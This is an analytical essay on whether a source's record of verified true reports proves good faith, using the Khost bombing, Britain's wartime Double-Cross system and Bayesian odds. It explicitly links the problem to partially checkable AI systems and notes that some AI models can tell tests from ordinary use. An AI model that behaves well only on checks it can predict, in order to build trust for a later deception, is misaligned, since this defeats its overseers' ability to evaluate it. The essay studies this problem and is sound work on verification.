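# Whether a record of verified true reporting can establish a source's good faith

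## The question and the argument from chickenfeed

An intelligence service gets much of what it knows from human sources, people who report to it in secret on matters it cannot observe for itself. The service can check some of what a source reports against an intercepted message, a photograph or another person's account, but much of it cannot be checked. Services therefore keep a record of which of each source's past reports they managed to check and whether they were accurate. When the checked reports prove accurate, the service places some of the same confidence in the unchecked ones.

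An old objection to this practice is that a hostile service may be secretly directing the source and giving him true things to report so that the other side will believe him. Officers call such material chickenfeed. If an honest source and a controlled one would both report accurately, accuracy on the checkable items is weak evidence of which one the receiving service has. Intelligence officers met this problem before it arose with AI systems whose answers people can check only in part.

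### The Khost case

In January 2009 Ali bin Zeid, an officer of Jordan's intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, brought in Humam Khalil al-Balawi, a physician who had been writing inflammatory anti-Western blogs under several online personas. After three days of fairly mild interrogation, Balawi seemed to give way. Bin Zeid offered him large sums for tips about al-Qaeda's leaders, and Balawi proposed to look for them in the tribal areas of Pakistan. *The Triple Agent*, Garber's review for the CIA's journal of Joby Warrick's 2011 book of the same name, describes what Balawi sent back. By the autumn he had sent a video of himself with a close aide to Osama bin Laden. In November he wrote that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, whom no Westerner had seen since 2002. His medical description of Zawahiri matched what the CIA knew.

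Other reports had deadlier results. "He was feeding us low-level operatives and we were whacking them," a former intelligence official said in NPR's *CIA Base Bomber Considered A Valuable Informant* (2010). Voice of America (2010), citing officials who spoke to The New York Times, reported that he had supplied verifiable information about lower-ranking members for several months. On 30 December 2009, Balawi came to a CIA base near Khost, Afghanistan, to discuss how to find Zawahiri. A group of officers had gathered to greet him. He detonated an explosive vest, killing seven CIA employees and contractors and two other people.

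The following October, the CIA director, Leon Panetta, wrote to his staff about the agency's internal review, in a message that Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010) printed in full. Panetta distinguished three things that a good record can seem to prove together: accuracy, access and good faith. Balawi had provided information "that was independently verified" and had "confirmed access within extremist circles". A secret relationship with him promised a great deal "if he was acting in good faith", but he was not. Good faith, which intelligence officers call bona fides, means here that the source really works for the service receiving his reports and is not secretly directed by anyone else.

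A record of true reports is direct evidence of a source's accuracy. It is also decent evidence of access, since a source who keeps reporting little-known facts must be getting them somewhere, although a hostile service could be giving them to him. It is weaker evidence of loyalty. In Balawi's case, the evidence about loyalty came from outside his reporting. Garber mentions that Balawi had tried to join the insurgency in Iraq and had named a daughter after a Palestinian hijacker. Twenty-five days before the bombing, another Jordanian officer told a CIA counterpart that Balawi might be a double agent. The CIA officer did not pass the warning on, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA inquiry finds ‘systemic breakdowns’ in Afghan bombing that killed agents*.

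It is less certain how much the record contributed to the disaster. Soon after the attack, Panetta wrote in an article quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA director defends agency after Afghanistan suicide blast* that this had not been a matter of trusting an asset, even one whose information "we could verify independently". By October his account had changed. According to Mother Jones' *CIA Suspected Bomber Was Double Agent* (2010), he told The New York Times that officers had eased the normal security procedures because they considered Balawi a reliable source. Other factors also contributed. The agency badly wanted Zawahiri, and the former official told NPR, "He looked good, and we were hungry." A trusted Jordanian officer had also vouched for Balawi.

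### Double agents, dangles and fabricators

Here, "controller" means the hostile service that secretly directs a source and decides what he may report. Ordinary usage is looser. The International Spy Museum's glossary, *Language of Espionage*, defines a controller as any officer in charge of agents.

Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, a 1962 article for CIA officers that the agency declassified in 1994, gives the most careful definition of a double agent. He is someone who works clandestinely for two services, gives at least one of them information about the other, and "wittingly withholds significant information from one on the instructions of the other". Begoum also allows for an agent whom a service manipulates without his knowledge, but calls him extremely rare. A double agent who fits the main definition need never report anything false. He has to conceal that someone else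 is directing him, and a service can verify every report he files without getting any closer to discovering this.

Begoum defines control as a case officer's capacity "to generate, alter, or halt agent behavior" through physical or psychological leverage, and insists that it comes in degrees. Even the service that the agent is deceiving has some control over him, because it sets his tasks. It can use this control to ask for things the controller would rather not supply.

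Balawi fits the definition if al-Qaeda counts as an intelligence service. Warrick counts one more turn and calls him a "triple agent", because the Jordanians believed they had recruited a militant to spy on his own side, when he was working for that side against them. It is unclear how early al-Qaeda began choosing what he sent. Garber, following Warrick, dates the plot to lure bin Zeid to December 2009, after the bin Laden aide's video and the news about Zawahiri.

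Some double agents begin as dangles, people whom a controller sends to volunteer to the other side. The KGB's Aleksandr Zhomov approached the CIA this way in the 1980s, and Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, calls him a "dangle-type double agent". A fabricator invents reports for his own gain and has no controller, so Begoum does not count him as a double agent.

Chickenfeed, in the museum's glossary, is "genuine, but not seriously damaging" intelligence that a service gives an enemy through an agent, to establish the agent's good faith. Begoum calls it build-up material. Sometimes the controller must give up something whose loss does serious harm, and such material is better called valuable feed. Balawi's reports could be either. NPR's anonymous official spoke of low-level operatives, whom al-Qaeda could replace, which would make the reports chickenfeed. A former official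 who spoke anonymously to AP said that the information had led the CIA to kill a number of al-Qaeda leaders, which would make it valuable feed.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the objection can take a stricter form.

1. A controller wants the receiving service to believe its source.
2. True reports on checkable items produce that belief.
3. The controller can afford to release many true reports.
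4. So a controlled source will also have a good record.
5. So a good record hardly separates a controlled source from a genuine one.

The first three premises are factual claims that can be tested against history. Premise 1 has exceptions, though it looks almost obviously true, because controllers sometimes run agents for other ends. Begoum mentions tying up the other side's officers and facilities, and propaganda, as when a Soviet-controlled agent works for a Western service for a year or two and then goes home to denounce his spymasters on the radio. For purposes like these, the source has to be interesting enough for the other side to keep, but they don't need to believe much of what he reports.

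Premise 2 is a claim about how officers and their institutions respond to success. Begoum takes it for granted, observing that the other service receives an agent's reports better when it regards him more highly, and that controllers therefore often pass build-up material before the deception. Good material may raise trust only up to a point. Darren LaBonte, bin Zeid's CIA counterpart in Amman, said of Balawi that "this guy is too good to be true", so at least one experienced officer had come to see the quality of the material as a reason for doubt. But the three worries Garber reports from LaBonte were about how the case was being handled: too many people knew of it, it was moving too fast, and Balawi was dictating the terms.

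Premise 3 is probably the weakest of the three. Begoum reports that the Soviet services would sacrifice information valuable enough to get an important double agent accepted. But the same article warns American officers who run double agents against passing material beyond what the agent could plausibly have obtained, and against creating a demand in the other service that they cannot later satisfy "without giving away too much". A receiving service that keeps asking for more and better material makes it harder for the controller to stay within these limits. How much a controller can give away will vary with the controller, the subject and how long the operation has to last.

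Premise 4 requires the controller to have some competence as well as willingness. The controller must know the truth about the matters reported, have some idea of what the other side can check, and control the agent's communications. Wartime Britain did all this unusually well. *OSS Double Agent Operations*, an article in the CIA's journal, quotes the British boast that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". A less competent controller might let through falsehoods that checking would expose.

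The word "hardly" matters because the conclusion is about probability. How much a record should raise a service's confidence in a source depends on how much more likely a genuine source is than a controlled one to produce it. Records also remain useful against fabricators. They have no controller to supply them with true secrets, so checking their reports is a fairly good way to catch them, and a service that stopped keeping records would be easier to fool. The argument also gives no reason to think that any particular source is controlled. Begoum calls volunteers "tricky customers" but adds that some of the agency's best operations began with them. A service that turned away everyone a controller might have sent would lose those operations too.

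### How armies grade their sources

Military practice often conflates accuracy with loyalty. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty Code, which assigns a letter to the source of a report and a number to its content. NATO still uses a version. The American version appears in *FM 2-22.3* (2006), the US Army's manual on collecting intelligence from human sources. Each letter combines a degree of doubt about the source's "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" with a description of his past reporting.

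| Grade | Label | Doubt about the source | Past reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | None | "a history of complete reliability" |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor | Valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some | Has provided valid information |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant | Has provided valid information |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks all three qualities | "history of invalid information" |
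| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluation | None |

Authenticity and trustworthiness come close to good faith, but under the manual officers judge them from a source's past reports rather than investigate them separately: "In every instance the rating is based on previous reporting from that source." Past reports therefore have to settle both columns, which has odd results. Grades C and D describe past reporting identically and differ only in the degree of doubt, and the rule gives an officer no obvious way to choose between them. A loyal volunteer gets an F on his first day, which the manual says is no sign that he "cannot be trusted", while an agent whose controller has fed him true information for two years can qualify for an A.

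The number is meant to offset this. A report gets a 1 if other independent sources confirm it and a 6 if it is so new that nobody can judge it, so an uncheckable report from a source with a perfect record should be graded A6. In practice, the two grades tend to be correlated. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cite a 1968 study in which graders mostly assigned matched pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and a 1978 study suggesting that graders use the letter as a cue for the number. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who criticised the scales in 2019 for their imprecise criteria, suggest that B2 is popular because it makes a report look valuable without making the grader look overconfident.

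Kelly and colleagues also asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and then 175 non-experts, to rate pieces of information described only by their letter and number codes. One comparison set A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, against E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable one. Both groups rated the A5 information as more trustworthy, although the question was about the information, not the source. The analysts tended to rate E1 as more accurate, however, so they had not simply ignored the confirmation. The participants saw no actual reports, which limits what the result can show about daily work. Still, it suggests that a source's reputation can lend trust to a report that other evidence contradicts. A good reputation would probably lend at least as much trust to a report that nothing contradicts because no one can check it.

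Other parts of American doctrine treat loyalty as a separate matter. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a compilation of official and published definitions, describes asset validation as a process for judging, among other things, a source's reliability and the "degree of control the case officer or others have". Begoum's checklist for running double agents calls for analysis of the agent's reporting, but also for early and repeated polygraph tests, record searches, surveillance and telephone taps. These methods take time and staff. Balawi never had a formal counterintelligence vetting, and Garber repeats Warrick's reasons: the CIA was busy with two wars, an allied service had recruited him, and policymakers were eager for a blow against al-Qaeda.

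## How a controller builds a true record

A service that checks a source's reports seldom sees how a controller would have prepared them, but a controller's account of one wartime operation survives. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes how British officers took over the spies Germany sent to Britain and used them to mislead German intelligence. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the agents' messages. He wrote the account as a secret report in the summer of 1945, with access to the files, and published it almost unchanged in 1972.

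The receiving service was the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. A section of MI5, the British security service, ran the agents from day to day. The Twenty Committee, whose Roman numeral XX makes a double cross, decided what the agents could tell the Germans. It met every week from January 1941 to May 1945. The earliest important agent, an electrical engineer with the cover name Snow, sent his first message under British direction in September 1939, from a cell in Wandsworth Prison. By July 1942, according to the popular-history site HistoryNet, the British were convinced that every German agent in the country was working for them.

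### From question to message

Work on a message usually began with a question from Germany. The Abwehr sent its agents long questionnaires, on subjects from the gauge of anti-landing wire to the egg ration, and by the autumn of 1942 it had asked about 354 factories and firms. An agent who ignored such questions would have ruined his own case, so the British had to send some answer. They could also see from the questions what the Germans did not yet know.

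The agent's MI5 case officer then worked out what this particular spy could have learned. The surest way was to go and look, so if the Abwehr asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent or a substitute travelled there and observed them as furtively as a real spy would. Masterman illustrates the danger of inventing details with a story about an interrogator who asks a supposed refugee to describe the ferry at a certain river. The man describes one, but there is only a bridge. For the same reason, agents who claimed to have a helper were supposed to have met a real person they could describe.

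Case officers also gave their agents good reasons for not knowing things. In 1941 the Germans arranged for an agent called Tate to receive £20,000. With that much money, he could go anywhere, so he would have had no excuse for failing to answer awkward questions. Tate therefore reported that he had taken a job on a farm to avoid military service and could get away only on occasional weekends.

MI5 could not judge alone what was safe to release. Giving the exact position of an aircraft factory, for example, might help the Luftwaffe bomb it. The Twenty Committee therefore included representatives of the armed services and the civil authorities, who weighed the harm a release would do against what the agent might achieve later. A competent authority had to approve every message in writing, a rule that Masterman puts before all others. The authority often cut a great deal. In Masterman's example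 of a report on the airfield at Northolt, the Air Ministry might strike out three-quarters. The MI5 section then invented material to fill the gaps and submitted that for approval as well, so the agents' reports were only "mainly true" even during the build-up.

The committee also compared the agents' reports with one another. If two agents contradicted each other on a fact the Germans could easily check, the Germans would distrust at least one of them. Reports that matched too closely would also look suspicious. An Abwehr officer who wanted confirmation could therefore find a second agent who agreed on the substance and differed in the details, much as two honest observers would. Under the US Army's grading scheme, such a report might well have earned a 1, the mark for confirmation by other independent sources, even though both agents answered to the same committee.

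Messages went by radio, in letters written in secret ink, or in person when an agent visited a neutral city such as Lisbon. British operators learned to imitate an agent's touch on the Morse key. Clerks kept everything, because an organisation loses track of what it has said more easily than a lone spy does. Snow's file grew to thirty-five volumes.

The British could then check whether the Germans had believed the message. Masterman refers only to "secret sources", which HistoryNet identifies as decoded German signals. By the end of 1941 the code breaker Dilly Knox had broken the Abwehr's version of the Enigma cipher, and his section decrypted 140,000 Abwehr messages over the next three and a half years. Many of them were reports from British-controlled agents that Abwehr stations were repeating to headquarters. This let the British drop what was failing and build on what was working, while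 a controller without such access would have had to guess what the enemy believed.

### What the truth cost

Masterman insisted on telling the truth wherever possible because he thought the Germans would believe a lie only "if it rests on a firm foundation of previous truth". Building a true record took at least months and often years, and during that time the agent was a liability.

The argument from chickenfeed had a doubtful premise about whether a controller can supply true reports without giving up too much. Masterman judged that in most cases the British could. The price had "usually not been so very great after all", since they had established many agents "without giving away anything especially secret or important". The Germans also covered most of the expenses, sending about £85,000 in cash between 1940 and 1945 to maintain what they thought was their own network. The British used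 the size of the payments as a rough measure of how far the Abwehr trusted each agent.

In early 1942 the army command responsible for defending Britain warned that controlling the enemy's spies was useless if the "danegeld of good information was too high", alluding to the tribute English kings paid to Viking raiders. It wanted the committee to consider giving up the agents altogether. Some agents did need information that the British would not release. Father, a skilled Belgian pilot, received technical questions about aircraft that a man of his training should have been able to answer. The British could find no replies that were both safe and plausible, and in June 1943 they posted him overseas. They never put an Irish parachutist called Basket on the air, because his main task was to send weather reports from Sligo, which they would not allow. An attentive receiving service might have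 noticed which questions came just before an agent fell silent or moved away.

### Making a true report harmless

True reports did the least harm when the information had little value. The Snark, a Yugoslav domestic servant, reported food prices and could keep doing so indefinitely without hurting anyone.

Other truths were safe because the Germans already knew them or soon would. A captured German handbook on the British army, dated April 1942, showed the British which units the enemy had identified. An agent who confirmed one of those entries would have given nothing away, and the Germans could have checked his report at once. When flying bombs began to fall on London in June 1944, the agents had to be accurate about conspicuous damage. Masterman remarks that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it was no use reporting that it had landed on a cinema in Islington, because the Germans would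 soon learn the truth. Some true reports helped the British. The Admiralty liked to let the enemy know about new defences before they were in place, to discourage attacks.

The British sometimes staged an event so that an agent could truthfully report it. Mutt and Jeff, two agents the Germans had flown from Norway, were supposed to be saboteurs, and by the autumn of 1941 the Abwehr seemed to be losing faith in them. That November, MI5 officers set off an incendiary bomb in a food store at Wealdstone. They had to deceive the press too, because the Germans would look for the story in the newspapers. The Abwehr then regained its confidence in the two agents.

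True details could also be combined into a false report. After Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London in September 1944, the agents reported the locations of real explosions in the centre of the city, but paired them with the times of other rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The Germans corrected their aim accordingly, and for four weeks in early 1945 the average point of impact moved east, away from the centre, by about two miles a week. Tate used a similar method at sea. He reported the loss of U-boats that had really sunk, but blamed minefields that did not exist. Red Cross lists of surviving prisoners confirmed the losses. Then a U-boat struck a real mine in the same general area, and the German navy closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its submarines. In both deceptions the British made sure that the part the Germans could check was accurate.

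A controller can also have true information arrive too late to be useful. The agent most closely associated with this technique is Garbo, the Spaniard Juan Pujol García, who came to Britain in April 1942. As the best-known story is usually told, Garbo wrote a letter with accurate news of the convoys for the Allied landings in North Africa on 8 November that year. It was postmarked before the landings but reached the Germans when they could no longer use it. Masterman discusses the landings at some length but does not mention this letter. He does record that one of Garbo's imaginary helpers lived in Liverpool and would have seen too much of the preparations, so as a precaution Garbo reported that the helper had fallen ill and died. The British placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

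Garbo repeated the trick on a larger scale in the early hours of 6 June 1944, when he radioed that the invasion of France was under way. According to HistoryNet, the warning came too late to help the defenders but early enough to raise his standing. Accounts differ on whether the Germans were listening. *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston radio series, says they received the message at three in the morning, whereas County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) says his handlers were not listening. If they were not, the delay was their own fault, and Garbo's standing would have risen further.

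True reports that arrive too late to act on are particularly good for building a record, because the receiving service can confirm them completely once the event has happened. If the service notes only whether each report was accurate, a warning that nobody could use counts for as much as one that saved an army. To tell them apart, the service would also have to note when each report arrived and what could still have been done in response.

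### The army that did not exist

All this preparation was for a lie about where and when the Allies would land in France. By early 1944 they could not hide that they would cross the Channel somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. They hoped to persuade the Germans that the attack would come later than it did, and at the eastern end, in the Pas de Calais. After landing in Normandy, they would pretend that a heavier attack on the Pas de Calais was still to come.

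German staff officers distrusted gossip from high places and preferred to draw their own inferences, so before the landing the agents mostly left them to work out the target from reports of where divisions were and what badges the soldiers wore. Some of the divisions were real and others imaginary. Together the reports placed a large force, the First United States Army Group, in south-east England, opposite Calais, though it did not exist in that form. A German map of 15 May 1944, which the Allies later captured in Italy, showed the false order of battle largely as the agents had reported it.

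Much of the information came from Garbo. By then he appeared to run a network of fourteen active agents and eleven useful contacts, all of them invented except himself, and MI5 puts the eventual total of his sub-agents at twenty-eight. In the early hours of 9 June, three days after the landing, he sent his German handlers a long message and asked them to pass it urgently to the High Command. He pointed out that no unit of the army group in the south-east had taken part in the attack, and he claimed that the Allies had seventy-five divisions in Britain on the day of the invasion, when they had about fifty. This time he also gave the Germans the conclusion, calling Normandy a "large scale diversionary operation", as quoted by The Local, a European news site, and saying that he expected the decisive attack to follow in the Pas de Calais.

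The day before, according to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo MI5's most extraordinary double agent*, the German High Command had authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army to move to Normandy. Immediately after Garbo's message, the panzer division went to Ghent instead. Another armoured division moved towards the Somme, and an infantry division that was probably on its way to the beachhead turned back. About seven divisions that the Allies had expected to meet in Normandy stayed near Calais for a fortnight. On 11 June, Berlin told the Abwehr station in Madrid that all of the past week's reports from Garbo's network "have been confirmed without exception". That judgement may have covered the message of 9 June, which was invented.

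Garbo's record may not deserve all the credit. The Allies were also broadcasting false radio traffic and displaying dummy landing craft, and Masterman calls it an "idle and unprofitable speculation" to ask whether the agents supported the radio deception or it supported them. The Germans may also have needed little persuading. Dudley Clarke, who helped plan Allied deception, held that a deception worked best when it built on something the enemy already feared.

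The deception continued to gain credibility after the landing. As real divisions crossed to France, German interrogators could confirm from prisoners that the agents had already identified them correctly. Because these reports were accurate, Masterman writes, the Germans "were disposed to believe with equal confidence in the rest", which described the troops, real and imaginary, still in England. Intelligence services ordinarily extend trust in this way from reports they can check to reports they can't, and the British had arranged for this reasoning to mislead the Germans. As late as July, the Germans thought the threat to Calais was as great as it had been in May.

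### Why failures did not spoil the record

The British had assumed that they would lose any agent who told a big lie, which they called "blowing" him. They repeatedly had agents report preparations for an invasion of Norway, and each time they expected the agents' careers to end when no invasion came. That seldom happened. The Germans had other explanations, such as that the agent had exaggerated what he saw or that the Allies had changed their plans. They thought it most likely that an honest agent had fallen for a British trick, since the landing craft he reported were really there and he could not have known that they were dummies. They found this far easier to believe than that he had been deceiving them for years.

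Continuing to trust an agent with a long record after a false report was defensible, because honest sources make mistakes and a service that dropped every agent after one bad report would soon have none. But a controlled source will report the same false thing as an honest source who has been deceived. The Germans thought more highly of the agents who led the Normandy deception after it than before, and Garbo's German handlers got approval to award him the Iron Cross.

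A long record cannot fully explain why the Germans trusted controlled agents, though. Scruffy, a Belgian seaman, arrived in September 1941 with secret ink and an address in Lisbon. The British had someone impersonate him and make crass mistakes on purpose. They wanted the Germans to see that he was under British control and conclude that the British were bad at running double agents, which would make the better-run ones look genuine. The Germans went on treating him as reliable, and the British had to drop the case. Masterman tells this story to show how hard it was to expose a "well-established agent", but Scruffy was a newcomer, so the reason the Germans trusted him seems to lie in the Abwehr itself.

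Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent. An officer's prestige depended on how good his agents seemed, and so, Masterman presumed, did his income. When Berlin or a rival doubted an agent, his recruiter was the first to defend him. Officers sometimes passed reports upwards without examining them closely, and headquarters rarely knew a case well enough to spot a contradiction. Information the British gathered after the war supported their suspicion that some officers had deliberately ignored warning signs, because a disloyal agent was better for their careers than no agent. The same vanity also gave the Abwehr some protection. It preferred agents it had found itself, so it almost never took a promising candidate the British put in its way. Masterman noticed a milder form of the fault in his own case officers, who could become obsessed with the "importance and impeccability" of their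 agents.

The Germans also trusted sources who made up their reports, which weakens the evidence that true reporting won their trust. Garbo had their confidence before the British gave him a single fact to report. For nine months he wrote to the Abwehr from Lisbon while pretending to be in England, working from a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable. He quoted an invented informant in Glasgow as saying that men there would do anything for "a liter of wine". Some of his guesses came close to the truth, but he also invented a convoy from Liverpool to Malta, and German forces made elaborate preparations to intercept it. Ostro, who also sent reports to the Germans, worked from the Iberian Peninsula with imaginary agents in England and no British controller. His information about the flying bombs was almost entirely false, and the Germans believed it. Masterman concluded that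 the British had been too cautious and could have risked more falsehoods. True reports probably mattered most where the Germans could check them in some other way, such as through prisoners or the Red Cross lists.

### An unusually lucky case

Masterman warned his successors that "such a combination of auspicious circumstances will surely not occur again." The fall of France in 1940 had cut Britain off from the Continent, so a spy could enter legally only through Sweden or Portugal. Most of the German network had fallen into British hands, which left almost nobody in the country to contradict the controlled agents. The British could also read the enemy's messages, and their opponents had their own reasons not to look too closely. A controller who lacks any one of these advantages will find it harder to keep up a true record and to profit from it.

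Even so, the system came close to collapse. By 1944 dangerously many people knew about it. German officers who wanted to change sides were another threat. A defector would be expected to name the agents in Britain, and if those agents then carried on as before, the Germans would realise that the British controlled them. The worst moment came in May, when the Germans trapped Artist, an Abwehr officer in Lisbon who was secretly helping the British, and took him back to Germany. He knew enough to betray several of Britain's best agents. The British shut down one of their most valuable groups of agents and waited to see what he would reveal, but the landings took place before the Germans had worked out what he knew. Masterman thought the system could hardly have lasted if the invasion had been delayed until the end of the year.

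## How far true reports shift the odds

The Abwehr judged its agents in Britain partly by how many of their reports had proved true. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much that count should have changed its confidence in an agent's good faith.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose a service thinks a source is seven times as likely to be genuine as controlled, so the odds are 7 to 1, and then learns something new about him. It estimates how probable the new evidence would be if he were genuine, and divides that by how probable it would be if he were controlled. The result is the likelihood ratio, and

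revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio above 1 favours the view that the source is genuine, and a ratio below 1 favours control. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

In *A Theorem for Prediction*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick explained the rule with two large boxes of poker chips. In one box 60% of the chips are red, and in the other 40% are. A gambler does not know which box he has. Each red chip he draws has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, in favour of the redder box, and each blue chip counts equally the other way. If he draws twelve reds and eight blues, putting each chip back, the four extra reds multiply the odds by 1.5 four times, from even to about 5 to 1, so weak evidence can become strong through repetition.

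Zlotnick then supposed that the gambler turns his back and an assistant calls out the colours, sometimes wrongly. The gambler can estimate from the assistant's record how often he is right, and discount his calls accordingly. This is roughly how services use a source's record, and it works if the assistant is merely careless. But if the casino is paying the assistant to call accurately until the gambler makes a large bet, the gambler can learn little from the record about the call on that bet. To allow for this, he has to include a dishonest assistant among the hypotheses from the start.

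### Three explanations for one record

Suppose a service starts by assuming a 70% chance that a source is genuine, a 20% chance that he is a fabricator and a 10% chance that he is under a controller. A genuine source's checkable reports are true 90% of the time, since honest people mishear things and draw wrong conclusions. A fabricator guesses right half the time. A controlled source is right 95% of the time, because his controller knows the facts and screens what he sends. These numbers are illustrative. The service checks ten reports and finds them all true.

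| Source | Probability at the start | Chance that one report is true | Chance that all ten are true | Probability after ten true reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 70% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Fabricator | 20% | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.06% |
| Controlled | 10% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 20% |

The service calculates the last column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of ten true reports, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. The odds that the source is genuine rather than a fabricator rise from 3.5 to 1 to about 1,250 to 1, so the record is very strong evidence against invention. It is no evidence against control, because the odds that he is genuine rather than controlled fall from 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

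*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, compares evidence of this kind to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness. A service that checked whether the record fitted an honest source would find that it fitted well, and might not check whether it also fitted a deceptive one.

The probability of control doubles for two reasons. The record has all but eliminated the fabricator, and his 20% has to go to the other two. This alone would raise the probability of control to about 12%. The rest of the increase comes from the assumption that controlled sources make fewer mistakes than genuine ones, and the result is sensitive to it:

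| Chance that a controlled source's report is true | Probability of control after ten true reports |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 27% |

The starting probabilities matter at least as much. If the service had started with a 1% probability of control and adjusted only the genuine source's share to compensate, ten true reports would raise the probability of control to about 2%. With the same adjustment, a starting probability of 30% would rise to about 51%. The record does little to remove any suspicion the service had before the reports came in.

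The suspicion therefore has to come from other evidence, such as how the source first made contact. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns against dismissing deception because nothing points to it, since a well-planned deception would leave little evidence. It recommends keeping the possibility open at least until a systematic search has found nothing. Bayes' rule supports this advice in one respect, because if a service gives control a starting probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An Abwehr officer who refused to consider that his agent had changed sides was in much the same position.

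### One decision behind ten reports

Multiplying 0.95 by itself ten times assumes that the controller's reports are true or false independently of one another. This is a reasonable approximation for a genuine source who reports on ten unrelated matters, since a mistake about one need not affect the next. It is a poor approximation for a controller who approves every report in order to build up an agent's reputation. Zlotnick notes in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that items of evidence can be independent if one hypothesis is true and dependent if another is.

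Suppose the controller makes a single decision at the outset. He has a 95% chance of deciding to build the agent up, in which case all ten reports are true, and a 5% chance of deciding otherwise, in which case all ten are false. Any one report is still true 95% of the time. But the chance that all ten are true is now 0.95 instead of 0.60, and after ten true reports the probability of control is 28% instead of 20%. If the source is controlled, the first true report shows which decision the controller made, so the other nine were bound to be true as well.

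In 1967, Zlotnick's colleagues used Bayes' rule to rework the intelligence from before the Cuban missile crisis. They grouped closely related items, such as several broadcasts on the same propaganda theme, and counted each group as one piece of evidence. Otherwise, an event that many people reported would have counted too heavily. By the same reasoning, ten true reports might count as ten pieces of evidence that a source is accurate, but as little more than one piece of evidence about whom he works for.

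Agreement between sources raises the same difficulty. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies Bayesian reasoning to human intelligence, imagines two people who each blurt out a seven-digit number, thinking they are only guessing. If they give the same number, the odds against coincidence are ten million to one, so the number must have come from somewhere. It may have come from the truth, or a rival service may have given it to both of them. The essay therefore advises analysts to trace how the information reached each source before they treat the agreement as confirmation. If the Abwehr had been able to trace the reports of two of its agents in Britain, it would have found that both sets came from the Twenty Committee.

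A record also becomes less relevant over time. Zlotnick makes this point about governments, whose assurances in one month may not reflect their policy in the next. Similarly, a source may be genuine when he files his first ten reports, then be caught by the other side and be working under its control by the eleventh.

### When the controller cannot predict the checks

In the discussion so far, a controlled source has had a good record because his controller keeps false reports away from the items the service will check. To do this, the source or his controller must know at least roughly which items those are. The British often knew, as with conspicuous bomb damage in London. Some AI models can similarly tell a test from ordinary use. Without such knowledge, a controller who wants to lie often must accept that some of his lies will be checked.

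Imagine that a source files 200 reports, that the service could check any of them at some expense, and that it picks ten at random after they have all arrived. If 40 of the 200 are lies, the chance that all ten checks miss them is

160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191,

which comes to about 10%. The service therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one lie. Its checks are now informative even when they find nothing. With the same starting probabilities as before, ten true reports chosen at random would lower the probability that this sort of controlled source is behind them from 10% to about 4%, where ten predictable checks had raised it to 20%.

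A false report would not prove bad faith either. A genuine source who is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten reports. The service would have to judge whether the false reports looked like honest errors, for example by checking whether they all pointed towards the same wrong conclusion.

Random checks are much less useful against a source who lies only once. If 199 of the 200 reports are true and the other is a decisive lie, ten random checks have a 5% chance of finding it. The service would need to check 180 reports to have a 90% chance. If all ten checked reports proved true, the probability that the source was of this kind would rise to about 28%, much as if the controller had chosen the checks himself.

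*From Unreliable Sources* describes an adversary who exploits this by sending many true reports of little value before "a single highly misleading and harmful falsehood". It argues that counting how often a source has been right is the wrong way to judge a report that important. The report should be compared with the source's earlier reports of similar importance, but there may be none, or too few for a percentage to mean much. A service can improve its chances by checking important reports more often than trivial ones. But the most important reports are often about what an enemy intends to do, and frequently nobody can check those until it is too late, even if the service selects them at random for checking.

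### An experiment with two cards

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied how people behave when someone can check only part of what they say. They recruited 540 students at the University of Nottingham and made half of them senders and half receivers. In each of thirty rounds, a sender saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were, but was free to lie. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand, which in the main version was good if the cards added up to at least 11. She earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, while the sender earned a point whenever she accepted.

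Some groups played with no checking at all. In others the receiver saw one of the two cards before she decided. Either she chose which card to see after hearing the sender's claim, or the sender chose which one to show her. The choice made a large difference to how accurate the senders appeared:

| | No card shown | Receiver chose the card | Sender chose the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad hands that senders reported truthfully | 12% | 19% | 20% |
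| Visible cards that senders had misreported, when they claimed a good hand | – | 30% | under 4% |
| Receivers' decisions that were correct | 52% | 78% | 77% |

Senders with bad hands lied at about the same rate whether they or the receiver chose which card to reveal. Yet receivers discovered a false claim in 30% of cases when they chose the card and in fewer than 4% when the sender did. When senders chose, they mostly showed their higher card, described it truthfully and lied about the other one. A receiver who judged them only by whether the visible card matched the claim would have thought almost all of them honest. The experiment thus reproduced, in a very simple setting, the gap between checked and unchecked statements that the argument from chickenfeed depends on.

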